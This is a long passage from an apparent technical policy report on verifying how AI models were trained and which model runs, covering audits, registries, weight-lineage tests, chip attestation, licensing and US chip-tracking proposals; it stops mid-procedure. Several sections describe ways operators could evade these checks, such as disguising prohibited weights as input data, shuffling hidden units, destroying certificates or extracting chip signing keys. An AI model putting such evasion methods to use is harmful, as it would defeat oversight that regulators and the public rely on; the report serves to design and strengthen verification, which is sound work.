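Auditing a random sample of steps can still take a large share of the original training time. In the 100-step run, Xia and colleagues planted two false reports and one skipped update, then had an auditing program choose ten steps at random. It accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, where the provider had falsely reported that the weights did not change. By then it had replayed 34 steps and used about two and a half minutes, 40 per cent of the original training time. It never reached the skipped update, which the researchers detected only when they directed the program to that step. The system raised no false alarms in 29 complete audits of an honest run on a smaller model.

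Their auditor has to see the model and the data. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for providers who keep their weights secret. It divides the training run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few steps. The provider hashes the values at the edges of each block and sends the hashes to the client. Later the client picks some blocks, and a trusted execution environment on the provider's side recalculates them. Because each block is small, the environment's protected memory never has to hold the whole model. If the provider tampered with 10 per cent of 1,000 blocks, the client would have a 65 per cent chance of detecting it by checking ten blocks.

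The system takes up a lot of storage. Training the 14-billion-weight model on 2,048 examples produced between 179 and 304 gigabytes of records, so 100,000 examples would produce roughly 9 to 15 terabytes.

| | Donaghy and colleagues | Jin and colleagues | Xia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of training | Pre-training | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with adapters |
| Largest language model | 1.6 billion weights | 14 billion weights | 14 billion weights |
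| Cost to the developer | About 5 times slower | 11 to 36 per cent more time (8 and 14 billion weights) | 13 to 50 per cent more time (7 billion weights) |
| Required match | Exact, on several kinds of hardware | Within a tolerance | Exact, on matching hardware |
| Who sees the weights | Everyone | Only the provider and its protected hardware | The auditor |

These overheads might be tolerable for fine-tuning services. But the tests ran for minutes or hours, and they don't show how the methods would behave in a long run across thousands of chips. (Zero-knowledge proofs are another option, but they cost far more computing.)

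Averaging two models can be even easier to check, because the verifier can repeat it in a single pass through their files. Distillation is harder to check, because a dataset commitment shows which text the student model was trained on but not which model generated it.

### When the model generates its own training data

Reinforcement learning, now a common part of post-training, raises the same difficulty at every step. Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at mathematics. The current model writes several answers to each problem, a program marks them right or wrong, and an update to the weights makes the correct answers more likely. The improved model then writes the next set of answers. The run therefore alternates between inference and training, and most of the training data doesn't exist when the run starts.

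This breaks some of the defences described above. Shavit saw no obvious way to extend the early commitment to such runs, because the developer can't commit to data the model hasn't generated yet. Baker and colleagues add that the verifier can't randomly shuffle the data. They suggest instead checking that the developer didn't generate the data in a way that would help a forger, but they don't work out how to do this check.

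A verifier who repeats only the updates can miss answers taken from a prohibited model. The developer could secretly replace some of the model's answers with the prohibited model's and list them in the transcript as the model's own. Repeating the update with those answers would still produce the recorded weights, so the segment would pass.

To catch the substitution, the verifier has to repeat the inference as well. For a sample of problems, it would load the weights from that point in training, generate the answers again and compare them with the transcript. It would then rerun the marking program and the update. The developer could at least commit in advance to the problems, the marking program and the random seeds for generating answers, which would leave it less freedom to invent data afterwards.

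Small rounding differences are a bigger problem here than in ordinary training. If one changes a token early in an answer, everything after it may change, and the verifier has to decide whether the mismatch is noise or fraud. The prototypes described above trained on fixed datasets, so they leave open how well this would work. Jin and colleagues' system can check both fine-tuning and inference, but as separate services.

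The marking can also be difficult to repeat. Sometimes another model does it, and if that model is still being trained, the transcript has to include its weights at each stage. If the model being trained can search the web, the developer has to save every page it reads, because the pages may change before the check. The verifier then needs some reason to believe that the saved pages are the ones the model read.

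## Model identities and registries

Once a developer has shown how it made a model, someone has to keep a record that an inspector can use months later. The usual proposal is a model registry. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) recommend in *AI Model Registries* that national governments set one up for the most capable models. Developers would report their contact details and each model's size, training computation, training data, general design, security measures and test results.

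The registry that McKernon and colleagues propose would tell a government a good deal about the industry, but an inspector could not use it to recognise a model, because two different models can match on size, design and computation. Their summary of recommended contents does not include a hash of the weights. They would also require registration only before the public gets access, since developers discard many versions before release, so a model that a company used only in-house would never have to be registered.

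### What an entry has to contain

An entry that an inspector could match to a run needs more. For N, the fine-tuned model in the earlier ledger, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry for N | What the inspector can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash of N's file, or a commitment to it | Compare it with the file loaded on the chips |
| Code | Hashes of the program that runs N and of the tool that cuts text into tokens | Check that the weights run as they did in testing |
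| Parent | Hash of M, dataset commitment, recipe | Trace N to M, or find all of M's descendants if M proves unsafe |
| Evaluation results | Tests, dates, hash of the file tested | Check that the testers examined N and not M |
| Permitted uses | For example, customer service only | Compare them with the work N is doing |
| Authorised sites | Data centre B, one copy | Treat a copy anywhere else as a violation |

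A developer may prefer to add a random string before hashing, because a thief could use a plain hash to confirm that a stolen file is genuine.

### Why a hash is not enough

Two copies of a model can behave identically but have different hashes. For example, suppose a network computes 2·*f*(3*x*) + 5·*f*(*x*), where *f* is a fixed function and each term is a "hidden unit". The file lists the weights going into the units as 3, 1 and the weights coming out as 2, 5. If someone swaps the units, the file lists 1, 3 and 5, 2. The sum is the same for every *x*, but the hash is completely different. A layer with 1,000 hidden units has more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible orders, so a registry can't list all their hashes in advance.

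People also change model files for ordinary reasons. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a common tool that reorders the rows of some weight tables when it converts models to run on personal computers. Quantization changes nearly every stored number. A registry that accepted only exact matches would therefore report many legitimate copies as unknown models.

Nor can an inspector tell from the two hashes that N came from M.

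### Signed records of each change

The simplest remedy is to require whoever changes a file to sign a record of the change. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* shows how this could work. C2PA, an industry coalition, developed its standard to show where photographs and videos came from, and the guidance extends it to models. The publisher signs a "Content Credential" that contains the hash of each file in the model and lists the model's "ingredients", which for a fine-tuned model are the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. Each saved checkpoint can also have a credential that identifies the previous checkpoint, so that later releases can be traced back to a shared ancestor.

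The same chain can extend to a model's outputs. An image can carry a credential that lists the model as an ingredient, so anyone who receives the image can look up the model. This depends on the operator attaching the credential, which a propagandist would not do.

For quantization, the record would contain the hash of the original model, the hash of the quantized model and the exact conversion program. If the program always gives the same result, a verifier can run it on the original and check that the output's hash matches the recorded one. For changes that are harder to repeat, the signature shows only who made the claim, so the verifier has to rely on the checks on training described above.

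Voluntary records leave large gaps. On Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, the field for a model's parent is optional and nobody verifies it. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a finding that more than 60 per cent of the models there document no parent.

### Recognising a model from its weights

When the record of a model's origin is missing or doubtful, an inspector who has the weight files can compare the model's weights with those of a suspected parent. Training starts from random numbers, and fine-tuning preserves much of the structure that training produces, so a derived model resembles its parent in ways that an independently trained model does not.

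Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turn this into a statistical test. It uses the same fact that defeats hashing:

1. Measure how similar the weights of models A and B are.
2. Shuffle A's hidden units at random, which leaves its outputs unchanged, and measure again. Do this 99 times.
3. Rank the original score among the 100. If the models are independent, A's original order has no special relation to B, and the score is equally likely to land anywhere. It comes first by luck only one time in 100.

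If model B is a fine-tuned version of model A, their units are still in nearly the same order and the original score ranks first. A faster variant of the test gives much stronger evidence from a single comparison. Zhu and colleagues applied it to all 210 pairs of 21 models that share the design of Meta's Llama 7B. The variant identified all 69 related pairs, and the chance that independent models would match so well was less than 1 in 10³⁰⁰. One of the derived models had trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as its parent had.

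An evader can defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues' second test runs the same text through both models and pairs up the units that respond alike. It does this twice, using two sets of weights in the same layer, and checks whether the pairings agree. A shuffle that preserves the outputs has to move both sets together, so the pairings still agree. The second test lacks the first one's mathematical guarantee against false alarms, though it behaved as hoped on 141 independent pairs. It also still worked when the researchers replaced a layer with a newly trained one twice as wide. They replaced only one layer at a time, and a determined evader could replace more.

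Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, get round the shuffling with algebra. In each layer they multiply the outgoing weights by the incoming ones, *M* = *W*ₒᵤₜ*W*ᵢₙ. If *P* is a shuffle, then (*W*ₒᵤₜ*P*ᵀ)(*PW*ᵢₙ) = *W*ₒᵤₜ*W*ᵢₙ, so the product stays the same. Independently trained models share a pattern along the diagonal of *M*, which would make strangers look related, so the method subtracts it:

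*R* = *M* − (tr(*M*)/*d*)·*I*

Here tr(*M*) is the sum of the diagonal entries of *M*, *d* is the number of rows and *I* is the identity matrix. The lineage score is the average similarity of the two models' *R* across layers. It is near 1 for related models and near 0 for unrelated ones. In the experiments, every fine-tuned, pruned or quantized descendant scored higher than every unrelated model, but the language models had only about 30 million weights and came from three independent ancestors. On public models of the Llama 2 design, the score correctly separated three related models from seven unrelated ones.

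The score is the same in both directions, so it does not show which of two models is the parent and which is the child, or whether they are siblings instead. A registry could help if it recorded when each model was created.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool is designed to search a library of known models for a match. For a model with 7 billion weights, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte file, always from the same positions, and compares this sample with the library. It tolerates quantization well. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 for similarity to the original and 0.003 for similarity to an unrelated model of the same shape. In a test on 15 public models, 13 of which had a parent among the eight candidates, the tool identified all 13 parents correctly and raised no false alarms. This result is encouraging, but a tool with a true success rate of about 80 per cent could also get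 13 out of 13.

The tool's developers don't claim that it can withstand deliberate evasion. They use several kinds of comparison, partly because a disguise that defeats one may not defeat another. If a model fails the direct comparison but passes one that ignores reordering, the mismatch is itself grounds for suspicion.

They also worry more about false accusations of copying than about failing to detect that two models are related. In 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between the weight patterns of a Huawei model and one from Alibaba. Huawei denied copying. The result was hard to interpret without knowing that unrelated models typically score 0.3 to 0.7. A registry that relied on such tests would also have to publish typical scores for unrelated models.

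### Recognising a model from its outputs

An inspector often has no access to a model's weights and can only send it prompts. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for this case. The tester sends the same random prompts to the suspect model, its possible parent and a set of unrelated "control" models, then compares the first token of each answer. If the suspect matches the possible parent on 600 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 450, the gap is far too large to be chance, so the test reports that the suspect was derived from the possible parent.

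On more than 600 public models with up to 4 billion weights, the method found 80 to 90 per cent of the true derivations. Between 5 and 10 per cent of the derivations it reported were false. That accuracy might be good enough to start an investigation, but not to penalise anyone. Nikolić and colleagues tested the method mainly in cases where nobody was trying to evade it, and they warn that deliberate changes to the outputs could weaken it.

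Similar behaviour is also generally a poor guide to a model's ancestry. Zhu and colleagues compared outputs and found that a programming model derived from Llama 2 differed more from Llama 2 than the original Llama did, even though Llama and Llama 2 were trained from separate random initialisations.

A developer can instead plant a fingerprint in a model, such as a particular answer to a secret question, and test for it later. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists fine-tuning, quantization, pruning and merging as changes a fingerprint should survive. The fingerprint in *FPEdit* (2025) survived merging 99 to 100 per cent of the time when the marked model made up at least 80 per cent of the merged model, but only 58 per cent of the time when it made up 70 per cent. Planting a fingerprint also requires the developer's help before release, which a developer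 who wanted to hide a model would have no reason to give.

A more promising method needs only the developer's training record. Language models retain recent training examples slightly better than older ones, and *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this as a natural fingerprint. The method measures the probability a suspect model assigns to each of a known model's training examples, then checks whether those probabilities rise with the order in which the known model was trained on them. If the developer shuffled the data at random, an unrelated model could match that order only by chance, even if its own training data was similar. In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned models, the odds of a chance match were at most about 1 in 100 million in all but six cases.

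The same idea can work on text alone, which would help an investigator who has only an anonymous piece of propaganda. Kuditipudi and colleagues repeat the last part of a model's training, such as the final 1 per cent, several times with the data in a different order each time. If the text is more probable under the original model than under the retrained versions, it probably came from the original or a descendant of it. This test needs only a few hundred tokens of text. Another version, which looks for phrases that overlap with the training data, takes less computation but needs several hundred thousand tokens.

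If a large model cost $100 million to train, repeating the final 1 per cent of its training once would cost about $1 million, and the investigator would have to do this for each suspected model. Still, this is the best evidence so far that a registry could help an investigator who has only text, provided that the registry keeps the order of the training data as well as the finished weights.

### What counts as a new model

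McKernon and colleagues would group similar models into families so that developers don't have to file a full registry entry for every version. A new version would need a full entry only if it exceeded the family's previous highest by, say, 20 per cent in size, training computation, amount of data or the results of a dangerous-capability test. Otherwise the developer would report only the version's name.

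The first three measures would miss fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards, because it adds almost no computation or data. The capability test might miss it too, and McKernon and colleagues say that reliable tests of this kind don't yet exist. For tracing, it makes more sense to record a model's identity separately from its approval. Every altered file would get its own short entry, which software could generate, and only some alterations would require new tests.

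An adapter makes even a short entry harder to define. An inspector who hashes only the base model will find a match even if an unregistered adapter is changing the model's answers. C2PA's guidance lets the publisher describe the adapter as a fine-tuned model that lists the base among its ingredients, or describe the base and adapter as two models working together. Either description would work for a registry as long as each run's record names both files.

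A merged model has several parents, so a family tree of models becomes a network. The proportions in which the parents were mixed can sometimes be recovered from the weights. Suppose three weights are 1, 2, 4 in one parent and 3, 2, 0 in the other, and the merged model has 1.5, 2, 3. Only a mixture of 75 per cent of the first and 25 per cent of the second fits. Bin Adil and Aamir solve the same problem with about half a million sampled weights for each type of weight table. In one merge with a published recipe, they recovered the proportions to within 0.011. Adding a second parent to the calculation always improves the fit a little by chance, even for a model that has only one, so they report a merge only when the improvement is large, and may miss a merge that someone has fine-tuned afterwards.

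Distillation leaves no link between the student model's weights and its teacher's, so both Zhu and colleagues and Thakur and Khoury count the two models as unrelated. This definition is sensible for a test on weights but poor for a regulator who wants to know where a dangerous capability came from. The registry would have to list the teacher as a source of training data and rely on the developer to report it.

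Changing the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) does not change the hash of the model's weights. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) uses a test collection called LeafBench, whose 149 instances include models with different system prompts as well as fine-tuned and merged models. Registering every prompt as a model would be impractical. If a permission depends on particular instructions, such as an instruction to refuse to discuss weapons, the deployment record can include a hash of the prompt alongside the model's identity.

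The hardest case is a model whose weights change during use, because each run also alters the model. A service that answered ten requests a second and updated its weights after each one would create 864,000 models a day. If every user had a personal version, there would be many more.

One solution is to register the update process instead of each model file. The entry would hold the starting weights, the update program and a commitment to the log of inputs, and a verifier could replay a stretch of the log in a trusted cluster. The log would be sensitive because it would contain users' conversations. Alternatively, a rule could require the operator to collect updates and apply them once a day. The model would learn more slowly, but each day would have one fixed version to register, which an inspector could compare with the model in use.

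Neither solution guarantees that earlier test results still apply. Limiting how much the weights may change would not be enough, because small changes can remove safeguards.

### What existing laws register

Several jurisdictions already require filings about AI, but they differ in what they put on file:

| Law | What the filing covers | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model | Notice to the European Commission once training passes 10²⁵ operations, plus technical documentation that the provider keeps for regulators |
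| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | System | Mainly contact details |
| China's rules on algorithms and generative AI | Service | Provider's name, field of use and a self-assessment |
| New York's RAISE Act | Firm | The developer's registration |

The EU has the most explicit rule on when a changed model becomes someone else's responsibility. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the cutoff is 10²⁵ operations. If the company can't find out the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the Act's threshold for that type of model. The threshold is 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

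The one-third threshold is a reasonable way to decide who has to do the paperwork, but it would work poorly for tracing because nearly all fine-tuning, merging and quantization falls far below it. The EU has postponed the separate duties for high-risk systems, which depend on how people use the AI, to December 2027 and August 2028.

China's filing system applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. According to McKernon and colleagues, providers have ten days after launch to file the basic information. The regulator publishes lists of approved generative AI services, and apps must display the name and filing number of the model they use. This connects a product to a named model more directly than the other laws do, though only through a label the operator supplies.

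New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers have to register from November 2026. McKernon and colleagues described a US federal reporting rule for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That rule ended in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order it came from.

None of these filings proves which model is running. A company could file a model in March and replace it in April with a fine-tuned version under the same name. The filing number and the documents would stay the same, and the regulator would need evidence from the company's servers to notice the switch.

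## Chips that report or restrict which model they run

A company's chips could show which model it has loaded today, which a government filing cannot. A chip has the model's weights in its memory during every run, so it can hash them and sign the result for an inspector to compare with the registry. Baker and colleagues consider this the most transparent way to check how someone uses AI chips, since the alternatives infer the chips' activity from outside measurements or staff reports. The difficulty is that the prover controls the building where the chips are kept.

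### An attested run, step by step

Take N, the fine-tuned model from the earlier ledger, which the registry allows only in data centre B. Evidence that N produced a certain answer would come about like this:

1. The machine starts up under secure boot, which lets it run only approved system software. A small program built into the chip checks the signature on the next program before loading it, that program checks the one after, and so on up to the operating system. The chip's maker normally signs these programs, though a verifier who distrusts the maker might be able to take over the role.
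2. The chip measures the software. It hashes each program as it loads and works the result into a running value, *m*ᵢ₊₁ = *H*(*m*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ), where *H* is the hash function and *p*ᵢ is the next program. If anyone changes a program or the order of loading, the final value changes too.
3. The approved software loads N's file and hashes the weights. If the registry holds a commitment instead of a plain hash, the software first adds the same random string that the developer used.
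4. The chip signs a statement with its private key. The statement contains the software measurement, the hash of the weights, and a random number that the verifier has just sent, so that the operator cannot hand in an old statement. It can also contain hashes of the user's request and the answer.
5. The verifier checks the signature, compares the measurement with the value from a correct start-up, and looks up the hash of the weights in the registry to see whether N may run there.

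Hashing a 1-terabyte file at 10 gigabytes per second takes 100 seconds. That is acceptable when a model loads but not for every request, so the approved software also has to stop anyone from changing the weights between requests.

Large models make this harder because their weights are spread over many chips. Each chip can hash its own slice, and the software can combine the hashes in a Merkle tree. But a dishonest operator might mix ordinary chips with doctored ones that report nothing. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip require a valid certificate from its neighbours before exchanging data with them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) noted that confidential computing on AI chips did not yet support work spread over several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation of chips would.

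### What the statement leaves open

If the key is still secret and the approved software has no exploitable flaw, the statement proves that a particular chip, running particular software, loaded a particular file. It doesn't show why the user wanted the answer, or anything about chips that never report.

A matching hash also doesn't prove that the declared file contained the only model on the chip. Weights and data are both tables of numbers that the chip multiplies together, so an operator could declare a small, harmless model and load a prohibited model's weights as if they were input documents. The hash of the declared weights would match the registry, while the code used the "documents" as weights. Baker and colleagues warn that someone could similarly hide a newly trained model in a cluster's output.

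They would make the operator declare which parts of memory hold weights, training data and users' data. The system software then checks whether the declaration is plausible given the code and the movement of data. During training, for example, the chips repeatedly pool their calculations to update the weights, so data that never takes part in this is probably not the model being trained. Baker and colleagues list detecting disguised models as an open research problem. Until someone solves it, attestation will work much better on operators who run standard, published code than on those who write their own.

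### Workload certificates

A single statement covers one run. Baker and colleagues propose that chips issue "workload certificates", signed records of how they produced each result, for every stage of a model's life. For N, the chain might look like this:

| Certificate | What went in | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Hash of M, dataset commitment, recipe | Hash of N |
| Evaluation | Hash of N, commitment to the test questions | Pass |
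| Deployment | Hash of N, hash of a user's request | Hash of the answer |

The hash of N appears in all three certificates, so an investigator can trace an answer to the model that produced it, then find out how that model performed in testing and how its developer made it. If the operator compresses N before deployment, another certificate has to record the compression.

Even if the evaluation runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), the developer might worry that cleverly chosen questions could extract the model. To prevent this, the approved program can limit the result to pass or fail and block access to individual weights. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential evaluations of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

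An operator who ran something prohibited would want to destroy the certificate for it. One defence is a counter in the chip that goes up with each certificate and can't be turned back. If the counter stands at 412 and the operator hands over 409 certificates, three are missing. Another is to record the computing time on each certificate and compare the total with the time the chips were available. Both defences depend on the approved firmware (the chip's own low-level software) staying in place. An operator who could replace it for one night could use the chips that night without producing certificates. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest a second counter that goes up whenever the chip runs without approved firmware.

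Much of this is still at an early stage. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that it would take one to four years to develop a TEE-based proof that the same model was trained, evaluated and deployed. They considered the problem solved in principle but were unsure whether existing chips were secure enough. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, reported that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were working on credible records of how a model was trained. Baker and colleagues mention a limited version of workload certificates that is already open source.

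The largest system to appear since then is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which became generally available in May 2026. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), it uses an open-source program on each server to send operating data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On the two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it adds a cryptographic attestation that the components are genuine and their configuration is intact. Nvidia offers the system to establish which chips a customer has and where they are. The attestation is close to the first half of an attested run, but a verifier would still need the weights' hash and a registry to compare it with.

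### Chips that need a licence

Certificates cannot reveal anything about a cluster that the verifier doesn't know exists. A chip that needs regular permission to keep working would deal with hidden clusters too, because their owners would have to keep asking for it.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes one such scheme, called offline licensing. A licence is a short message, signed by the regulator, that names the chip and sets a limit. The chip checks the signature and works until it reaches the limit, which can be a date or a number of operations. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a licence for 10²¹ operations would last about 11.6 days at full speed. The operator can bring the next licence on a portable drive, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection.

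The regulator could refuse to renew a chip's licence if its workload certificates were missing or showed a prohibited model. A smuggled chip would become useless when its licence ran out. Scher and Thiergart estimated in late 2024 that firmware updates could add licensing to existing chips in one to three years. They thought such licences were very unlikely to withstand a state's attempts to bypass them unless inspectors also had physical safeguards, such as cameras in the data centre.

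Licensing also gives the issuer the power to shut down someone else's data centre. Baker and colleagues describe a milder version for agreements between rivals. Some of the prover's own chips approve all of its licences, and the verifier monitors those chips' communications, so it learns of every licence but cannot refuse one.

### Chips that refuse unapproved models

A licence controls whether a chip works at all, while a stricter rule would control which models it runs. The registry would sign the hash of each approved model. The chip would hash any weights it was about to load, and load them only if the registry had signed that hash. Baker and colleagues call chips that will not run prohibited work "compliance-locked".

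Restricting chips to approved models would prevent violations that attestation can only report, but it would also block a lot of ordinary work. An engineer who fine-tuned or compressed a model would need a new signature before running it. A training run produces new weights at every step, so it would need a permit that covers the process instead of a particular weights file. Disguised weights are also a more serious problem than they are for attestation, because a chip can only block an unapproved model if it detects that the numbers in its memory are a model.

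One way to reduce the burden is to exempt small users. Petrie and colleagues suggest a rule for small-scale work that only limits how many chips an owner may connect. This would leave researchers and start-ups free to experiment, but small deployments would go unchecked.

Scher and Thiergart estimated that restricting nearly all AI chips would take two to six years from late 2024. The low end of that range has now arrived, and the closest measure before the US Congress concerns only where chips are located.

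### How well today's chips resist their owners

All these schemes fail if someone extracts a chip's signing key or bypasses secure boot. Companies usually buy confidential computing to protect their data from a cloud provider or a hacker. In verification, the party that might cheat owns the machine, can study it in a laboratory for months and may have the resources of a state.

Baker and colleagues describe the record of hardware security features up to mid-2025 as mixed at best. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Apple, SpaceX and Nvidia have all had failures in secure boot. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related technology. There has also been progress, and publicly known methods can now unlock an iPhone only if its software hasn't been updated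 for several years.

The most relevant result came in October 2025, when researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company published an attack called TEE.fail. With physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment, they extracted signing keys from current Intel server processors. They could then make AI work appear to be protected by Nvidia's confidential computing when it was not. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to withstand such physical attacks. That may be acceptable to a bank that rents machines in a guarded cloud facility, but it is a problem for a verifier, because the person the chip is supposed to report on has physical access to it.

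Chipmakers' testing practices are another concern. Intel reported that its own staff found all 21 hardware vulnerabilities it discovered in 2024, though it has worked with partners on security reviews. Nvidia said it had no programme to pay outsiders for finding flaws. Security academics told Baker and colleagues that hardware companies rarely ask leading laboratories to attack their products.

More secure chips would take time to arrive, partly because security features can slow a chip down or delay its release. Makers can fix some flaws in firmware, but they can't fix most flaws in the hardware. Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing that many H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

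Today's attestation is still useful where a company would face serious penalties if caught cheating, and where outsiders help guard the machines. In a dispute between rival states, a signed statement from an unguarded machine is weak evidence. Baker and colleagues list ways to strengthen it, including installing tamper-evident cameras and taking apart a random sample of chips to compare them with their published design.

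### FlexHEG: a separate processor in a sealed box

Another option is to have a separate chip handle security. Petrie and colleagues designed one such system, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It combines an auditable "guarantee processor" with an enclosure that detects tampering.

The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything outside it, and can read all the data and instructions that pass in either direction. Its design would be open source so that rival governments could check it for hidden flaws. It can record what the AI chip does, encrypt the results, sign claims about them, and block the work if its rules require it. The processors in a cluster can also combine their records, so they could, for instance, certify that a training run used fewer than 10²⁶ operations without revealing the exact number.

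For stronger guarantees, Petrie and Aarne favour a design called an interlock, in which data has to pass through the guarantee processor on its way to or from the AI chip. The verifier then doesn't have to trust the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest building the interlock into the network card, which connects a server to the others in its cluster, because an outside company might be able to make a suitable card without the chip designer's help.

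The guarantee processor on the network card would have to check data as it passed or keep only random samples, because there is too much traffic to store in full. Baker and colleagues estimate the traffic between servers at around 100 gigabytes per second per device, enough to fill a 1-terabyte drive in ten seconds. The processor would also miss the even faster traffic between chips in the same server. A model small enough to fit in one server might cross the network card only when it loads, and after that the card would carry little more than requests and answers.

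The enclosure protects both the AI chip and the guarantee processor. If someone tries to open it, a circuit wipes the secret keys, and it can also blow microscopic fuses to permanently disable the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues would keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. Claims about past work only require that an inspector can later see signs of tampering. Promises about future work require a circuit that destroys the keys or disables the chip, because a government willing to break an agreement openly wouldn't care about leaving evidence.

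Rules for AI are likely to change faster than the hardware, so the guarantee processor can accept new rules. A rule might limit the size of training runs, require a test before deployment or allow a model to run only with a certain safety filter. The processor installs an update only if enough of the designated parties approve it. Those parties could range from the chip's owner to a group of states. To keep owners from ignoring updates, the processor could block the AI chip after, say, three months without one.

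Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add such functions to AI chips:

| Version | Main advantage | Main weakness | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built into the chip or its circuit board | Hardest to bypass | Needs the chip designer's help and can't be added to existing chips | 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older chips at the frontier |
| Retrofitted | Works with existing chips | Easier to separate from the AI chip | Under 2 years to design and test one version, according to Scher and Thiergart in late 2024 |
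| Firmware only | Needs no new hardware | Relies on the chip's existing security | 1 to 3 years for licences, according to Scher and Thiergart in late 2024 |
| Software in a TEE | Outside companies can develop it themselves | Relies on the TEE | Early work under way in April 2025 |

The estimate for built-in hardware is the sum of two delays. It might take one to four years to change the leading chip designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in frontier development. If a manufacturer had begun in April 2025, the process would end between late 2028 and early 2033.

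Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. By their figures, built-in hardware could not meet that date, so the retrofitted version is the more realistic way to have FlexHEG early. However, someone could divert its chips between the factory and the workshop that fits the enclosures.

As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers might accept a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent in typical circumstances, 5 per cent if regulations required it and 20 per cent with support at the highest level. For a $10 billion data centre, that would be $100 to 200 million, $500 million and $2 billion. The enclosure must also let out the heat from a powerful chip and almost never raise false alarms, which could destroy the chip. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is technically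 feasible, but they expect early ones to compromise on security and to support only simpler rules.

### US proposals in late 2026

The main US proposal for chip security features is the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop companies from smuggling advanced chips to China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. It would not require chips to identify models. In early December 2026, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, which was the last approval it needed from congressional leaders. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

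The requirement may not lead to any new feature in the chips, because the text that a House committee passed in March counts "periodic on-site audits" as a security mechanism. The text, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal training, also gives the department up to a year to impose the rule. Rehman objects that smugglers could move chips before an expected inspection, and says inspections should therefore be random or at very short notice.

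If the department did require tracking, one option would be to measure how quickly a chip replies to a signal. Data travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond can be at most 100 kilometres away. The chip would sign its reply to show that no other machine had answered. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That could often show which country a chip is in but not which building. The method also relies on the same secret key as attested inference, so anyone who extracted the key could place a machine near the approved site to answer for a chip somewhere else.

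In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said Nvidia staff had told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

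On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the system already covers more than 100,000 chips. That is equivalent to about 2.5 per cent of the data-centre chips Nvidia shipped in 2023. Nvidia did not give a start date for the requirement or specify penalties for customers who ignore it.

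Even reliable tracking would not show who was using a chip, because a Chinese company can rent one in Malaysia without moving it. The Commerce Department has tried to address this with rules on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026.

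## Checking which model ran by recomputing its outputs

Attestation relies on a key inside the prover's chip. A verifier that doubts the key is still secret can instead repeat the run on a computer it trusts. If a company claims that N, the fine-tuned model from the earlier ledger, produced a certain answer, the verifier can give N the same request and see whether it produces the same answer. The prover's chips don't need any security features for this, because the verifier checks only the output.

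### The procedure

A full check would go like this:

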